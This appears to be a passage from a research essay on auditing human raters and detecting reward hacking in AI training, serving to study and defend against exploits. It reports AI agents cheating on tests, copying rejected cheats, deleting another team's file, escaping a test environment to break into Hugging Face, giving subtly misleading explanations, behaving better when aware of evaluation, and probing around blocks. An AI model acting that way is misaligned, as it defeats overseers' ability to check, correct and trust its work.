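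The last column assumes that the expert has an independent 50% chance of catching the exploit in each exploit program. Suppose instead that half of the experts always try large inputs and the other half never do. If one expert does the whole audit, they have a 50% chance of missing the exploit, however many programs they judge. It's therefore safer to divide the sample among several experts who work in different ways.

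Finding one example may not be enough either, because it could look like an ordinary slip by the rater. The experts would have to re-judge about 630 approved outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least three examples of an exploit that occurs in 1% of them.

An audit finds an exploit more easily once it has spread. In the earlier training example, the exploit starts at 1% of all programs and about 1.6% of approved ones, so experts who always recognize it need to check 183 approved programs. After training with the weaker drift penalty, it makes up 71% of approved programs, and they need to check only three. Even a very small regular audit should therefore stop an exploit from taking over unnoticed, if experts can recognize it.

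A developer might save money by auditing only outputs that already look suspicious, but this can miss a lot of cheating. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, which evaluates AI models, describes how it looked for cheating by OpenAI's o3. On one set of research tasks, it first checked runs with unusually high scores. It then read every run in the three groups of tasks where it had found cheating, and found far more examples.

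*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) also found a lot of cheating by individually auditing 1,518 records of AI agents working on cybersecurity tasks. When agents weren't told not to cheat, 37.1% of successful runs involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. An earlier study had put the share at 3.4%. More careful reading may not explain the whole gap, since the two studies may have covered different models and runs.

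### Paying people to search

Most of the outputs in a random sample will be fine, so a developer may get more for its money by paying people to look for wrong outputs that raters approve. A searcher submits an output with proof that it is wrong, such as an input that makes a submitted program fail. The developer mixes the output into the ordinary work of several raters, without the proof, and pays a reward if most of them approve it. Because the developer doesn't have to spot the error itself, this can uncover exploits that its own experts would have missed.

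Prizes can motivate a great deal of searching for exploits. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on AI models, reports that the company has paid over $1 million in prizes in contests to get past models' safeguards. The 19 contests since September 2024 have produced 8.5 million conversations, or roughly 12 cents in prizes for each. These contests test models rather than raters, and a developer who adapted them to test raters would also have to pay for the raters' time.

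Software can do some of the searching. Gupta and Joshi cite a program that repeatedly attacked the tests for a well-known set of software repair tasks. For 28.5% of the tasks in the sample, it found a wrong fix that passed the tests, compared with 18.4% when it had only one attempt at each task. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) present BenchJack, a system that directs coding agents to search AI benchmarks for ways to score well without doing the task. They based it on eight kinds of flaw from past incidents, so it should be good at finding new examples of those flaws, but there is less reason to expect it to find a ninth kind.

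The main weakness is that searchers find the exploits they can think of, which may not be the ones the policy learns in training. They could submit hundreds of clever programs that the policy would never write and miss a dull one that it writes constantly. The developer can reduce this problem by accepting only outputs that the policy produced. Even then, the number of submissions won't show how common an exploit is, because searchers will focus on the exploits that earn them rewards most easily.

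### Withholding error types

The developer can also measure how well raters catch types of errors they haven't been taught. It sorts known wrong outputs by error type, leaves some types out of the raters' instructions, practice and feedback, and then tests raters on both the taught and the withheld types. If raters miss 10% of the taught errors and 15% of the withheld ones, their skills carry over well. If they miss 80% of the withheld ones instead, a high score on known-answer questions is very weak evidence that they will catch new errors.

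This addresses the argument that a high score reflects general ability, which is otherwise hard to settle. But the developer needs about 60 examples of each withheld error type, as with any other type, to show that raters miss fewer than 5%. Raters also judge real work without being warned about errors the policy may already be making, so some bad labels will get through. And the developer can't explain a withheld item to a rater who gets it wrong, because the type would then no longer be new to that rater. One solution is to withhold different types from different groups of raters, so that some raters know each type.

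The results will probably be too optimistic, because the developer can withhold only error types that somebody has already recognized. Withholding the types that took longest to discover would be a tougher test.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents. It hides exploits in coding and command-line tasks in a way that lets software reliably detect when an agent uses one. It then varies how much the prompt reveals about the exploit, to test whether a warning also prevents exploits it doesn't cover.

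### Discovery takes time

Suppose a team re-judges 60 approved programs a week. If an exploit stays at 1% of approved programs, the team needs five weeks for a 95% chance of finding it. By then, a developer who updates the policy every week will have trained it five times on labels that count the exploit as correct. If the exploit is spreading, the team should find it sooner, but the exploit will also be doing more damage.

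Adding the exploit to the known-answer items improves only future judgments. The developer also has to find and correct the old approvals, retrain the reward model, and repair the policy. How well the repair works can depend on which model the drift penalty uses as its reference. In the training example, the exploit had reached 60% of outputs. Suppose that raters now approve only 10% of exploit programs, and that the developer retrains with the stronger drift penalty ($\beta = 0.35$). If the reference is the original model, the exploit falls to about 0.3% of outputs. If the developer has already replaced that reference with the current policy, the exploit falls only to about 29%. This is a good reason to keep old versions of the policy.

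There is some evidence that rejecting an exploit doesn't stop AI agents from copying it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on AI agents that could see their teammates' submissions. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. Of the agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no earlier submissions to look at, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Vaid didn't train the agents on the cheats they saw, so this is only an analogy for a policy that has learned from bad labels.

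### Errors that experts miss

Most of these repairs rely on experts to recognize an exploit. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) measured how well experts do on a difficult task, checking sentences from long research reports written by AI systems. The experts were PhD students, and each checked reports on questions they had posed themselves, in an area where they had published at least one paper as first author.

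A quarter of the sentences were hidden known-answer items. The researchers made the false ones by altering real sentences from the reports to include errors they had seen AI systems make, such as misreading a source or reversing cause and effect. For the true ones, they chose narrow claims they could check against a cited source. The students knew there were hidden tests and that they had to pass them to get full pay.

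The students judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. About four in five of those claims were false, so someone who rejected everything would have scored around 80%. These figures imply that they accepted at least a quarter of the false claims. Their answers would normally have become the answer key for everyone else.

Huang and colleagues then opened the key to challenge:

1. An AI agent checked the same claims without seeing the students' answers as a guide to the truth.
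2. Where the agent disagreed with the current answer, it had to submit its evidence.
3. The student compared the two cases and changed the answer only if the agent's was stronger. The researchers had warned that either side could be wrong.
4. The process ran again with a better agent, starting from the revised answers.

Accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4% after the first agent, 85.3% after the second and 90.9% after the third. In the first round, the students changed their answer in 80% of the cases where they had been wrong and the agent was right, and kept it in 83% of the cases where they had been right and the agent was wrong, so they weren't simply deferring to the agents.

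But the student and the first agent were both wrong on 11.2% of the hidden claims, and the first round corrected none of these because the procedure reopens a claim only when the two disagree. Better agents must have corrected some of these mistakes later, since final accuracy was higher than it could have been otherwise. The hidden errors were all of kinds that the researchers had already listed, so the 90.9% doesn't measure how well the method would find an unlisted kind.

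The whole benchmark of 944 claims took more than 400 hours of expert work. On the main test set, the three extra rounds of challenges took less time than the initial checking, about a third of the total, because there were fewer disagreements to settle each time. Reviewing only a random half of the disagreements would still have raised accuracy to 85.3% by the end.

Huang and colleagues also looked at existing answer keys, and their agent disagreed with 29 of 188 labels in a set of scientific claims. In 12 of those cases, the evidence supplied with the label didn't support it. Raters could challenge answer keys too. In the programming example, a rater who finds that a supposedly correct program fails on large inputs could submit the failing input and get the key changed.

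Someone still has to notice an exploit before the answer key can list it as an error. If it fools the raters, the experts and any AI agents that help them, its recognition rate $q$ is zero, and an audit of any size will miss it. The key may even list it as good work, and raters who approve it would then get full marks. To find such an exploit, the developer needs evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of the output, such as a program failing once people start to use it.

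### Do exploits get trained away?

People do find many exploits. OpenAI tracked down the goblins, and the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update became obvious within days. If developers reliably found exploits and trained models to stop using them, they could tolerate imperfect rater checks, because no exploit would last long.

Gray Swan's tracker, launched on December 1, 2026, gives this view some support. It includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, with results for 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026; roughly, "OpenAI and Anthropic AI agents cheat far less than competitors") gives a rate of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Rates for other developers' models varied widely. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated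 in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

This looks like a rapid improvement. Earlier in 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* lists rates from 7.8% to 14.1% on AISI's cybersecurity tasks, with 12.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* covers other tests of that model. The tasks and definitions of cheating differ, so the difference between rates isn't a reliable measure of progress, but the low rates for the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are good news.

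Whether Gray Swan's test can reveal unlisted exploits depends on how it works. Gray Swan's researchers write the scenarios themselves and keep them private so that they don't end up in training data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant run five times. An agent counts as cheating if it interferes with the scoring, meets its target by a method that defeats the purpose, or goes beyond what it is allowed to do. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

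Keeping the scenarios private prevents a model from learning the answers, but the test still covers only the scenarios on its list. The broad definitions help, because crossing a boundary can count as cheating even if the scenario's author hadn't thought of the method. InternetUA recalls an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. A rule about boundaries would cover that even if nobody had predicted it. But the test can register an unlisted exploit only if it comes up in one of the 25 scenarios and the scoring recognizes it. If the agent cheats but its work looks honest, the run counts as clean.

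In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) informally tested Claude Fable 5.2 on a benchmark of tempting opportunities to cheat. The model almost never cheated in most environments, but it cheated in about 10% of runs overall. When the automatic grader flagged a run, peralice at first thought the grader was wrong because the model's explanation sounded so honest. A closer look showed that the grader was right. The explanation gave slightly different numbers from those in the code, and the difference changed what the solution did. The model also exploited weaknesses in a separate task, where nobody had planted them as a trap.

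The experiment also suggests that low cheating rates on tests may not carry over to ordinary use. When a line added to the prompt described one environment as a benchmark of agent behavior, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The post describes these results as very tentative, since the work took only a couple of days.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, and 36% of those of Claude Opus 5.5, readings of the model's internal activity linked a choice it made to treating the situation as a test. cheema criticizes Anthropic for not estimating how much this changes the model's behavior, or in which direction. Known-answer items have the same weakness when raters can recognize them as tests.

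Suppressing one exploit can also lead to another. In Kouremetis's study, stricter instructions reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But under the strictest prompt, the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web toward probing the system that ran the test, and four models cheated more than before. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a similar case in which developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, and agents tried other commands to get around the block. Neither case involved training a model on corrected labels, which might have more general effects. Gupta and Joshi do describe a training run in which attempts to tamper with the evaluator failed and became rarer, then returned and succeeded, until almost every output involved cheating.

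A developer who measures a low cheating rate could check for new exploits by having experts read a random sample of the runs that passed as clean. If the experts read 299 runs and found no cheating, the developer could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such runs contained an exploit those experts would recognize.
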